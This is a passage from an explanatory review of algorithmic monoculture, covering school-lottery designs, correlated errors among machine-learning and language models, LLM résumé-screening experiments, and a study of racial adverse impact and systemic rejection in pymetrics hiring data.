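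*Assigning more students to their top choices* (Ashlagi, Nikzad and Romm, 2019) compares a single lottery used by all schools with separate lotteries at each school, when pupils rank all schools at random and there are about as many seats as pupils. For any fixed number k, as the market grows, the share of pupils who get one of their top k schools approaches zero with separate lotteries but a positive level with a single lottery. This is because, with a single lottery, a pupil rejected by one school probably has a bad number and is unlikely to displace anyone at the next. With separate lotteries, the pupil has a new number at the next school and may well displace someone, who then displaces someone else. These chains of rejections move many pupils far down their lists.

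In Peng and Garg's model, monoculture gives every placed applicant their first choice. A single school lottery does not, and Ashlagi and colleagues prove only that at least half of placed pupils can expect theirs. The schools in their model are small, so some fill up by chance before others, whereas Peng and Garg's firms are so large that demand is exactly even across them.

New York had to choose between the lotteries when it redesigned its high school admissions, which assign more than 90,000 pupils a year. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, describe the redesign, on which they advised the city from 2003. Officials first leaned towards separate lotteries, which seemed fairer because a pupil with a bad draw at one school would get another chance elsewhere. They changed their minds because, in simulations with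 pupils' actual lists, a single lottery gave more pupils one of their top choices. Even with a single lottery, about 1,500 pupils, or 1.9% of the sample, could have moved to schools they preferred without making anyone worse off.

Amsterdam started with separate lotteries for equity reasons. Some families then found that they would both benefit from swapping places, and sued for the right to do so. The city moved to a single lottery in its second year. When each pupil has only one lottery number, no two pupils can want each other's seats, because the one with the better number would already have taken the seat they preferred.

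Ashlagi and colleagues report that, in both cities' data, the single lottery put more pupils in their top choices but also left more without a school. Officials tend to publicise how many pupils get their top choices. In Washington, they reported in 2017 that fewer than 60% of pupils had an offer from their top choice and 85% had one from any of their three choices. Those figures don't compare lotteries, but a city that judges itself by how many pupils get their first choice will tend to prefer a single lottery.

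### Why a single lottery can leave more pupils without a school

The number of unplaced pupils is higher, despite the fixed-places result, because real pupils don't list every school. New York allows 12 choices, and most applicants use fewer.

Suppose schools A and B are popular and have 50 seats each, while C has 100 seats, more than it can fill. Of 200 pupils, 100 list only A and B, and the other 100 list one of the popular schools first and C second. Each group splits evenly between A and B as first choice. With a single lottery, the 100 pupils with the best numbers get their first choice. Half of them had also listed C, so 50 of the pupils who listed only A and B are left without a school. With separate lotteries, pupils who listed both A and B have two chances at a popular seat, so they take more of those seats. If lottery numbers run from 0 to 1 and higher is better, the cutoff for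 a popular school rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. Only 76 pupils get their first choice, but 38 go without a school instead of 50, because more of the pupils who listed C end up there.

So a shared score can leave more people without a place if some places stay empty and some applicants don't apply for them. Castera and colleagues mention a 2023 theorem by Nick Arnosti that is consistent with this. Compared with separate lotteries, a single lottery helps pupils who list few schools and hurts those who list many. In hiring, the people who would lose from a shared model are those who apply for many of the contested jobs and have no safe alternative.

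### When only some applicants get the same score everywhere

Employers or colleges may also have the same information about some applicants but not others. US colleges with test-optional admissions see the same test score for applicants who submit one, and rely on their own judgement for the rest. Castera and colleagues show that this difference alone can create inequality between groups.

Suppose two equally popular colleges each have places for a quarter of the applicants. Both colleges use the same score for half the applicants, and each scores the other half independently. All scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the cutoff is again about 0.62, so each college makes offers to 38% of each group. Applicants with a shared score get a place 38% of the time, while those with separate scores get one 62% of the time because they have a second, independent chance. An audit of either college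 alone would not reveal this gap, since its offer rate is the same for both groups. Both groups are also equally likely to get their first choice.

The applicants with separate scores benefit from the others' shared ones. If everyone's scores were separate, the cutoff would rise to 0.71 and only half of these applicants would get a place. An applicant is therefore best off when colleges score that applicant independently but share their scores for everyone else. Castera and colleagues prove that this pattern always holds with two colleges. With three, it depends on cutoffs falling as correlation rises, a condition that failed, though only slightly, in 38 of the 324 cases they simulated.

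### Firms that chase the same applicants

In a stable matching, no firm has an empty place while someone it would accept is still looking. Real employers may not reach a stable matching, because they interview a few applicants, make offers, and sometimes find that those applicants have taken other jobs.

*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Jackie Baek, Hamsa Bastani and Shihan Chen, models a market that ends after one round of interviews. Each firm makes an offer to everyone who passes its interview, and an applicant with several offers picks one at random. If n firms interview the same person and their interviews always have the same result, each firm hires that person with probability s/n, where s is the shared score, the person's probability of passing.

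Suppose two firms can each interview a fifth of the applicants, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both firms interview everyone above 0.8, they hire 18% of all applicants between them. If they instead divide up everyone above 0.6, they hire 32%, and neither firm would gain by changing its list.

The 18% is a poor result for an accurate score. Two firms that ignored the score and chose whom to interview at random would also hire 18%, because they would interview more people between them. They would hire 24% if they used separate, crude screens that showed only whether an applicant was in the top 40%, and each picked half of that group at random. So where firms don't coordinate, separate judgements can fill more posts by spreading interviews over more applicants.

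The loss from all firms pursuing the top scorers grows with the number of firms. When each can interview only a tiny share of applicants, N firms that spread out hire almost N times as many people as N firms that don't. With a very large number of firms that can each interview a tenth of the applicants, spreading out increases hiring about fivefold if interviews always agree and tenfold if they are independent. A firm may then interview the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants but not the second. More applicants are also hired when they clearly prefer some firms, because the less popular firms then look further down the ranking. In one computed case with 15 firms, this raised the share of applicants hired from 55% to 61%.

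These figures overstate the problem for any employer that can go back to its list after a failed search. Baek, Bastani and Chen suggest that real hiring falls somewhere between their single round and a stable matching. A college with a waiting list is probably close to a stable matching, while a small firm that gives up on a post after two refusals is closer to the single round. A shared score could reduce the number of people such firms hire. The model isn't based on hiring data, so it can't show how many posts go unfilled this way.

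### Vacancies that stay open

Employers also leave posts empty rather than hire someone who scores too low. Peng and Garg rule this out by assuming that firms always prefer to fill their posts, but they acknowledge that the number of people hired might change without this assumption.

In the example with strong and weak applicants, suppose two firms have room for everybody but refuse anyone who scores below 0.6. With a shared score they hire half of the applicants. With separate scores they hire 74%, including 84% of the strong applicants and 64% of the weak. Hedden and Raghavan object that a fixed cutoff adds jobs by assumption. This is fair when the number of jobs is limited, but in a labour shortage the jobs already exist, and more of them stay empty under a shared score. Separate scores do slightly lower the proportion of hires who are strong, from 60% to 57%.

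## Do separately built models reject the same people?

Two firms with screening models from different vendors can still turn down the same people if the models make correlated errors, meaning mistakes about the same applicants. The theory's predictions depend on how common such errors are. In Peng and Garg's large markets, for example, polyculture selects better applicants only if the firms' errors are mostly independent.

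Experiments since 2022 have mostly found that separately built models share more errors than they would by chance, but fewer than copies of the same model would. The experiments show much less about how many good applicants every model would reject, because few of them separate mistaken rejections from correct ones.

### Shared training data and shared base models

In a 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues tested their component-sharing hypothesis, which proposes that shared components make outcomes more alike. They had no hiring data, so they counted each wrong prediction a model made about a person as a failure when calculating their ratio of observed to expected failures.

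The tests of shared training data used public records. On data from 1,000 German credit contracts, one model predicted whether the loan was good or bad and another whether the amount exceeded 2,000. On US Census survey data, three models predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models in each test were trained either on one shared sample of people or on separate samples of the same size from the same population.

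Models trained on the same sample generally failed more of the same people than models trained on separate samples, although error rates were almost identical. But in some runs separate samples produced as much overlap or more, and the difference faded as the samples grew, since large samples from one population are much alike.

Bommasani and colleagues also calculated the ratio for racial groups in the Census data and found values near 1, lower than the ratio for individuals. For example, suppose two models each assess the same four people, two from each of two groups, and both models fail the same one person in each group. Half of the people fail at both models, twice the baseline of a quarter, so the ratio for individuals is 2. But each model fails exactly half of each group, so the ratio for groups is 1, and an audit that compared only groups would miss that the same people fail at both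 models.

The results for shared base models fitted the hypothesis less well. Developers now often adapt a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, to a particular task. If the hypothesis is right, models adapted from the same foundation model should overlap more than models trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, with one model detecting earrings and another necklaces. The models trained from scratch overlapped the most, and those built on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, overlapped less. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch had picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP had learned from a much broader set of images.

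The failures of models built on CLIP overlapped more when CLIP's parameters were kept unchanged than when all of them were retrained. A similar test with text gave the same result. However, a method that kept 99.92% of the text model's parameters produced about as much overlap as one that retrained them all, so the number of parameters models share is a poor predictor of how much their failures overlap.

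In all of these experiments, the models predicted different things, such as a person's employment and health insurance. Two hiring models for similar jobs predict nearly the same thing, so the groups they reject could overlap considerably more.

### Commercial systems and hard cases

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses an existing audit of rival commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. The audit ran the systems on eleven datasets between 2020 and 2022. It tested three systems on each of three tasks, which were recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands and classifying the sentiment of a text.

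In all eleven datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of face photographs, their error rates were 28%, 34% and 39%. With independent errors, all three would have misread 3.8% of the photographs, but they actually misread 15.2%. Across the datasets, the share that all three got wrong ranged from 0.2% to 18.1%, and it was often about half the error rate of the best system. In those cases, a user whom the best system failed had about a 50% chance of being failed by the other two as well.

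When one system improved, the people whom all three had failed gained little. Amazon's sentiment system cut its error rate on one dataset by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. It corrected 78 of the examples that all three systems had got wrong, but it also made 78 new mistakes on examples that the other two were already getting wrong, so the number that all three got wrong didn't change. Across all the cases in which a system improved noticeably, errors shared by all three made up 27% of the errors the system could have corrected but only about 10% of those it did correct.

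We would expect this if some examples are harder than others. Toups and colleagues checked this explanation in several ways, including with a face dataset in which ten people had labelled each photograph. The systems failed together more often on photographs that the labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that nearly all the labellers labelled the same way.

The clearest evidence that models fail together because some cases are hard comes from medicine. Two models and two board-certified dermatologists judged 656 photographs of skin lesions, and biopsies established which lesions were malignant. The models failed together more often than independent errors would predict on the photographs both dermatologists got wrong, but not on those both got right. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, so replacing separate human judges with separate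 models doesn't necessarily increase the overlap.

However, models and dermatologists can differ in which patients their shared failures affect. For photographs of the darkest skin tones, the share that both models got wrong was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline, while for the lightest it was 1.5 points below. The dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone.

Examples may also be hard because of how the models were built. If every vendor trains mostly on photographs of light skin, all of their products will have difficulty with dark skin. Toups and colleagues could not test this, because the companies disclose very little about how they build their systems. They calculated that difficulty could explain all of the overlap only if about a quarter of the examples were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average, which they consider extreme.

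### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, can score a résumé without special training. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) first compared such models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

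On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, each question has three wrong answers, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. When two of the 71 models there were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the rate among 349 models was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Random guessing is a lenient baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't allow for this.

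When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Accuracy made a bigger difference on Helm. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and that the share rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of such questions, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A firm that turned to a second supplier for an independent opinion could therefore end up with nearly the same model.

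Later tests on stronger models also found that more accurate models have more overlap in their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The average correlation was 0.42 for three of Google's Gemini models and 0.20 for five small open models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

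Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for each item's difficulty, measured by how many of the small models got it wrong. The correlation among the strong models barely changed. But this adjustment only accounts for difficulty that affects small models, whose errors were almost unrelated to those of the strong models. The strong models' errors could still be correlated because some items are hard for all of them without being especially hard for the small models.

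Another possible cause is mistakes in the reference answers. When a model is right more than 90% of the time, these mistakes can account for a sizeable part of its apparent errors, and all accurate models will seem to make those errors together. On a second dataset, about safety, the same three models' answers differed from the reference answers 29% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Either the models tend to get the same cases wrong or some of the reference answers are doubtful.

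Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the choices of the other 36 to estimate how many errors the pair would share just because some wrong answers attract many models. They measured how alike two models are by compressing their written answers to open-ended questions. If two sets of answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they share many patterns. The least similar pairs still shared more errors than the baseline predicted, though the excess was about half as large as among the most similar pairs. Similarity of meaning, the more usual measure, hardly predicted shared errors.

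These studies mostly compare models two at a time, whereas systemic rejection depends on what all of them do together. Pairwise figures can't settle that. Suppose applicants fall into four equal groups, and three firms each reject two of the groups:

| | Firm 1 rejects | Firm 2 rejects | Firm 3 rejects | Rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First market | A and B | A and C | A and D | 25% (group A) |
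| Second market | A and B | A and C | B and C | nobody |

In both markets, any two firms jointly reject exactly a quarter of the applicants, as they would if their decisions were independent. But in one market a quarter of the applicants face systemic rejection, and in the other none do.

Chen (2026) proves the general point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and tests it on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), while the pairwise correlations implied only about 2.3%. The estimate is rough because it rests on just 17 problems, but it suggests that pairwise studies understate how often all models fail together.

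Human judges also make the same mistakes as one another, and studies differ on whether models do so more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, whereas correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. On the skin lesions, the humans' mistakes overlapped more than the models' did. None of these studies compares recruiters with hiring models, which would matter most here.

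### Applicants whom twenty models all pass over

Kim and colleagues also ran a hiring experiment with 20 language models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model rated how well each of 60 real résumés fitted each of 30 job postings on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé–job pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error.

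For two typical models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation comes from the method. If the human rater is too harsh on a résumé, every model looks too generous, so the rater's mistakes appear in all the models' errors. If the human ratings were as noisy as each model's and all the mistakes were independent, the measured correlation would still be 0.5.

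Kim and colleagues then simulated markets in which every firm ranks all 60 applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. They call an applicant whom no firm interviews "systemically excluded", which is systemic rejection in the sense used here. The result for 20 firms with 20 different models falls between two cases that follow from arithmetic:

| How 20 firms rank the applicants | Applicants whom no firm interviews |
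|---|---|
| All with the same model | 75% |
| Each with a different language model | about 20% |
| Each at random | 0.3% |

The 20% is about 60 times what independent random choices would produce, and Kim and colleagues stress that using many models does not solve the problem. But 20% is less than a third of the figure when all firms use a single model. Most of the systemic rejection disappears when firms use different models, even though those models have highly correlated errors. Which models the firms chose mattered less. Systemic rejection was slightly higher when they all picked from one company's models, or used the latest model from each company, than when they used a random mix.

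The remaining 20% can't be read as an error rate. The résumés come in equal numbers from three fields: general IT, web development, and consulting and finance. All 60 people apply for the same job, so about 40 of them come from outside its field. Twenty careful recruiters working separately would also pass over many of those 40. Kim and colleagues note that some exclusion may be acceptable when résumés are a poor fit, but their exclusion rate doesn't take the hand ratings into account, so it doesn't show how many of the people whom no firm interviewed were qualified.

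Giving every firm the same job description also raises the figure. Real applicants apply for different jobs, and someone unsuited to one may suit another. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. If accuracy and overlap keep rising together, today's models could leave more people without an interview, but they might also make fewer mistakes about who deserves one.

### What happens once firms fill their posts

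In the simulation above, each firm interviews a fixed number of people, but hiring isn't modeled. Kim and colleagues therefore simulated a second set of markets with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one vacancy. Half of the applicants end up without a job no matter how the firms rank them.

The results largely match Peng and Garg's predictions. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found a job got one higher on their own list, and additional applications helped least. With a shared model, someone who applied to all 30 firms was about twice as likely to find work as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. Extra applications still help a little with a shared model because each firm has a single post that a better-ranked applicant may not want.

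Diversity among models helped employers less than the theory suggests. Judged by the hand ratings, the firms as a group hired worst when they all used one randomly chosen language model. They hired best when each used one of the five companies' latest models. Although those models overlapped more than a random mix did, their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. The comparison was small, covering only the 30 applicants and 15 jobs with hand ratings, but it shows that an employer who chose a weaker model in order to be different could hire worse people.

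### Training that makes models agree

Developers build language models in two broad stages. They first train a base model to predict text in a very large collection of documents, then post-train it to follow instructions and give the kind of answers they want. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models from ten developers to find out which stage makes the models' hiring decisions more alike.

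The researchers used patterns in real job advertisements and online career profiles to create vacancies in 76 occupations, most of which require a bachelor's degree. For each vacancy, the model chose which of two applicants with similar backgrounds to interview. The researchers gave one applicant a name and graduation year that signalled race, sex and age, in eight combinations: Black or white, male or female, and under 35 or over 45. Each model made every choice 20 times, with that applicant listed first in half of them, for a total of 121,600 decisions per model.

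Bone and colleagues count a model as rejecting the altered profile if it chooses that profile in fewer than half of the 20 trials. They call the profile systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models reject it. If each model were independently and equally likely to favour either applicant, about 1% of profiles would be systemically excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

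Much of the increase in the exclusion rate probably reflects better selection, which Bone and colleagues describe as the main reason for it. How well applicants' job titles, skills and degrees matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. Agreement between models rose mainly in the part of their decisions unrelated to race, sex or age.

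The exclusion rule counts applicants whom every model rejects, whether the models share an error or correctly prefer the other applicant. All ten models compare the same pair, so if they always identified the better applicant, they would all reject the other one. They would then exclude about half of the altered profiles, far more than the 17.3% that Bone and colleagues treat as a warning sign. A real applicant who loses to a strong rival at one firm will usually face different rivals at the next.

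The rule may also undercount rejections by the base models. A model that always picked the first applicant shown would choose the altered profile in exactly half of the trials, so it would have no rejections under the rule.

The differences between groups are better evidence of bias, because the eight versions of a profile have the same qualifications. Exclusion rates ranged across groups from 12.2% to 21.7% with the post-trained models and from 2.9% to 8.3% with the base models. Age accounted for most of the difference. The post-trained models excluded an average of 20.1% of the older profiles and 14.5% of the younger ones.

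In Bone and colleagues' data, some of the bias against older applicants was present before post-training, though they describe it as new. Five of the ten base models were significantly less likely to choose the older version of a profile. On average, the base models chose older applicants about 2 percentage points less often than younger ones. Post-training widened the average gap to nearly 6 points, and the gap grew in eight of the ten models. There was no comparable pattern for race or sex. The models tended to favour Black and female applicants slightly, and most of the change in those preferences came from a few models.

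Olmo's developer has published versions of the model from several points in post-training. The age penalty doubled from about 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers, and hardly changed afterwards. The same step produced the biggest improvement in how well the model responded to qualifications. This is only one model, but if the pattern holds for others, developers could not simply skip the step that increases the bias, because they would lose that improvement too.

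Hossain and colleagues gave three small models further training with GRPO, a method that rewards a model for better answers, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that supervised fine-tuning makes models agree. All three models had already learned to follow instructions before the experiment began, so any agreement it produced would already have been present.

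Exclusion rates depend heavily on how the model is prompted. Bone and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that showed the model one applicant at a time and asked for a rating from 1 to 10. Exclusion rates were then below 1% for the base models and between 47% and 55% for the post-trained models, depending on the group. The difference between base and post-trained models was in the same direction as before, and older applicants again did worse, but neither 17.3% nor 50% is a usable estimate of the exclusion rate applicants face.

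The study's models are also fairly small, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, because each had to fit on a single chip, and the profiles are a few lines each, not full résumés. A comparison with human employers is still useful. Bone and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which US employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, but employers varied greatly. According to Bommasani and colleagues' 2022 paper, about a fifth of firms in that research accounted for nearly half of the racial bias. An applicant who meets a biased employer can often find a less biased one elsewhere, but a bias that eight out of ten models acquire in training is harder to avoid.

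### Separating shared mistakes from poor fit

Newer résumé tests suggest that language models agree less on applicants than on benchmark questions. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) compared several models' final verdicts on the same résumés and found limited agreement, even though all the models came from OpenAI. GPT-5.1 gave higher scores than GPT-5.2, particularly for content and structure.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that the same score out of 100 means different things in different models. If two firms use different models but both require a score of 70, one may therefore be stricter than the other, much as if they had set different cutoffs for one model.

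The same audit gave models four résumés and asked them to choose one. The strongest résumé was the most likely to be chosen, but its chances depended on its position in the list. Two firms using an identical model can therefore reach different decisions about the same person because their applicants arrived in a different order. This variation would reduce outcome homogenization, though for a reason unrelated to merit.

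To find out how many people are wrongly rejected everywhere, researchers need applicants whose relative quality they know. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, constructed résumés in which one candidate is clearly better qualified than another, and found that many models could not consistently pick the better one. Some also failed to abstain when two candidates were equally qualified. If many models screened such résumés for many jobs, researchers could count the qualified people whom every model rejected, which neither Kim and colleagues' exclusion rate nor Bone and colleagues' does.

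## Four million job applications screened by pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues (2026) measured how often real applicants fail at every employer they try, using records from pymetrics, the vendor that screens people through online games. Experiments with made-up résumés can show how often models agree, but they can't measure this outcome for real applicants. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and contain 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Each applicant has an anonymous ID, so the researchers could follow each person across employers.

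About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. The jobs were spread around the world and ranged from warehouse labour to financial analysis and software development. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, though more than half gave no country. The most common city was London.

### The games, the models and the data agreement

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk tolerance, processing speed and altruism. For example, pymetrics inferred how much risk they would take from a game in which they popped balloons. It then scored them with the model trained on the client's own employees. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe these models as support vector machines in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). The models they examined used 64 measurements of gameplay to find the boundary that best separated the client's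 strong performers from a sample of other players. A high score therefore means someone plays like the client's current staff. Wilson and colleagues did not examine whether such people do the job well once hired, and Bommasani and colleagues had no data on it.

The cutoff for a recommendation is a percentile of 0.5, but pymetrics recommended 58.2% of real applicants at the average position, rather than exactly half.

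Pymetrics gave the researchers the data voluntarily, under an agreement that the 2026 paper reprints with names removed. The company had 30 days to review any planned publication and could remove confidential information, but it could not change or block the findings. If the findings were negative, the company could start fixing the problems and have the publication describe its efforts, though the paper describes none. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it within 24 hours of the agreement's end. Their access expired at the end of 2025, so anyone who wants to recheck the results will need a new agreement with Harver, which now owns pymetrics.

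### What the earlier audits tested

In the United States, the usual first test for discrimination in hiring is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a model recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. A federal guideline treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of adverse impact, which is a substantial disadvantage to one group, whether intended or not.

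In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) stated that it removed bias from each of its algorithms before use and checked them frequently afterwards. Wilson and colleagues had examined the first claim in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics paid for their audit through a grant to Northeastern University, which received all the money before the auditors reported their findings. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked at pymetrics, but the auditors chose the tests and kept control of the results.

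Wilson and colleagues inspected the code and documentation for seven completed models and confirmed that the models did not take race or sex as inputs and that the code correctly calculated impact ratios. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by tampering with the data on a client's employees, and failed. The software did not prevent a pymetrics data scientist from putting an untested model into use, but each model required a completed checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable protection and concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

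However, that audit covered only the tests pymetrics ran before a model went into use. In those tests, pymetrics scored a reference group of past players, typically more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each racial group. Applicants for a particular job may play differently from the reference group, so a model that passed could still have an impact ratio below 0.8 among real applicants. Wilson and colleagues recognised this risk but were partly reassured because pymetrics said it also tested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. They did not audit those later tests.

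Pymetrics' own researchers published an analysis of 60 models and about 400,000 real applicants. They reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black applicants compared with white applicants, well above 0.8. But the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10 across models, so if they followed a bell curve, roughly one model in ten fell below 0.8.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Bommasani and colleagues first combined all the applications in their data and, like pymetrics, found no impact ratio below 0.8. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90.

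A pooled ratio of 0.90 can hide a severe disparity at some positions. Suppose five positions each receive 100 white and 100 Black applicants, and only one of the five treats the groups differently:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 1 to 4 | 240 of 400 | 240 of 400 | 1.00 |
| Position 5 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
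| All five pooled | 300 of 500 | 270 of 500 | 0.90 |

The researchers usually give a starker example. Their Stanford HAI summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Sarah Bana, a co-author, told Smith that they found roughly this pattern. But only 4 of the 877 positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, and many more would have if large disparities in opposite directions had cancelled out. The disparities at some positions seem mostly to have been diluted by fairly equal treatment at others, as in the table.

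Pooling can also create a disparity where none exists. Suppose a vendor recommends 80% of applicants for one position and 40% for another, regardless of race. If three quarters of white applicants apply for the first position and three quarters of Black applicants apply for the second, the pooled rates are 70% and 50%, a ratio of 0.71, although the vendor recommends both groups at the same rate within each position. Analyzing each position separately can therefore rule out a disparity as well as reveal one. It is also closer to the purpose of the US guidelines, which apply to an employer's selection for a particular job.

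### Results for each position

For each position, Bommasani and colleagues checked whether the impact ratio was below 0.8 and whether the difference was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant differences by chance, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged positions to 5%. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, which removed about half of the 1,746 positions.

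| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Applications to those positions | Applicants who tried at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 39,986 (25.87%) | 30.70% |
| Asian | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 115,317 (14.74%) | 18.53% |
| Hispanic | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 2,081 (1.56%) | 2.03% |
| White | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 5,232 (0.82%) | 1.09% |

Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact rises to 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants. These figures may also matter, because a regulator who investigates one employer tests far fewer positions and so has less need to correct for chance results.

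The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions because some flagged positions were very popular. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Adverse impact by sex was much less common, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

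Some publicity for the study misstates these results. Both Stanford HAI and Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* report that 26% of Black applicants applied to a position with adverse impact, but 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%. Stanford HAI also claims that the tools increase racial bias. The study can't show this, because nobody recorded how human recruiters would have judged the same people. The paper does cite a large US experiment that found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, but that experiment measured discrimination differently.

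The race data are also incomplete, since about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because they could not test positions with too few reports. The percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who disclose their race play the games differently from those who don't. Pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that it had compared its records with those of four clients and found similar disclosure rates across groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison comes from the company and doesn't show whether applicants who disclose their race play like those who don't.

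Nobody has established what caused the disparities. Bana told Smith her guess is that some behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. She said circumstances can shape how people play the balloon game, for example, because someone at the poverty line may see risk very differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Pymetrics also trained its models on clients' existing staff, who may not have been very diverse.

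Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The closest thing to a reply is a July 2025 audit, which predates the study and is summarised for applicants in pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*. BABL AI reviewed tests that Harver had run on applicants from 2024 to comply with New York City's audit law, and passed the product overall. Black applicants had the highest selection rate, 59.0%, and the lowest impact ratio for any group large enough to count was 0.91.

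Those results are better for Black applicants than the pooled results for 2018–2022. The models may have improved, but a different mix of jobs could also explain the difference, and the audit again combined all positions. It also left out about 317,500 people whose race was unknown, roughly two thirds of the applicants. It therefore neither confirms nor refutes the position-by-position findings.

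### How often applicants failed everywhere

Systemic rejection concerns individuals, unlike adverse impact, which concerns groups. Bommasani and colleagues did not report systemic rejection by race, so their results don't show whether Black or Asian applicants were more likely to be rejected everywhere they applied.

To measure systemic rejection, they grouped applicants by the number of applications, k, that each had made. For a group of N applicants:

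- observed rate = (number of applicants with no recommendation) / N;
- baseline rate = the average, over all N applicants, of (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ).

Here s₁ to sₖ are the selection rates of the positions one applicant chose, so the product is that applicant's independence baseline.

It matters that the baseline multiplies rejection rates separately for each applicant. Suppose half of the applicants each apply to two lenient positions that reject 20% of applicants, and the other half each apply to two strict ones that reject 80%. If the decisions were independent, 4% of the first group and 64% of the second would be rejected twice, so the baseline is 34%. Someone who squared the overall rejection rate of 50% would get 25% and mistake the effect of strict employers for homogenization.

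Among people who made four applications, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who made ten. This rate was above the baseline for every number of applications the researchers tested, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance.

In the earlier example, where each firm rejects half of its applicants, four independent applications would all fail for 6.3% of people and ten would all fail for 0.1%, compared with 50% under one shared model. The pymetrics results are much closer to independence than to a single shared model. Even so, people who made ten applications to pymetrics clients faced about the same risk of systemic rejection as they would have with only four or five independent applications.

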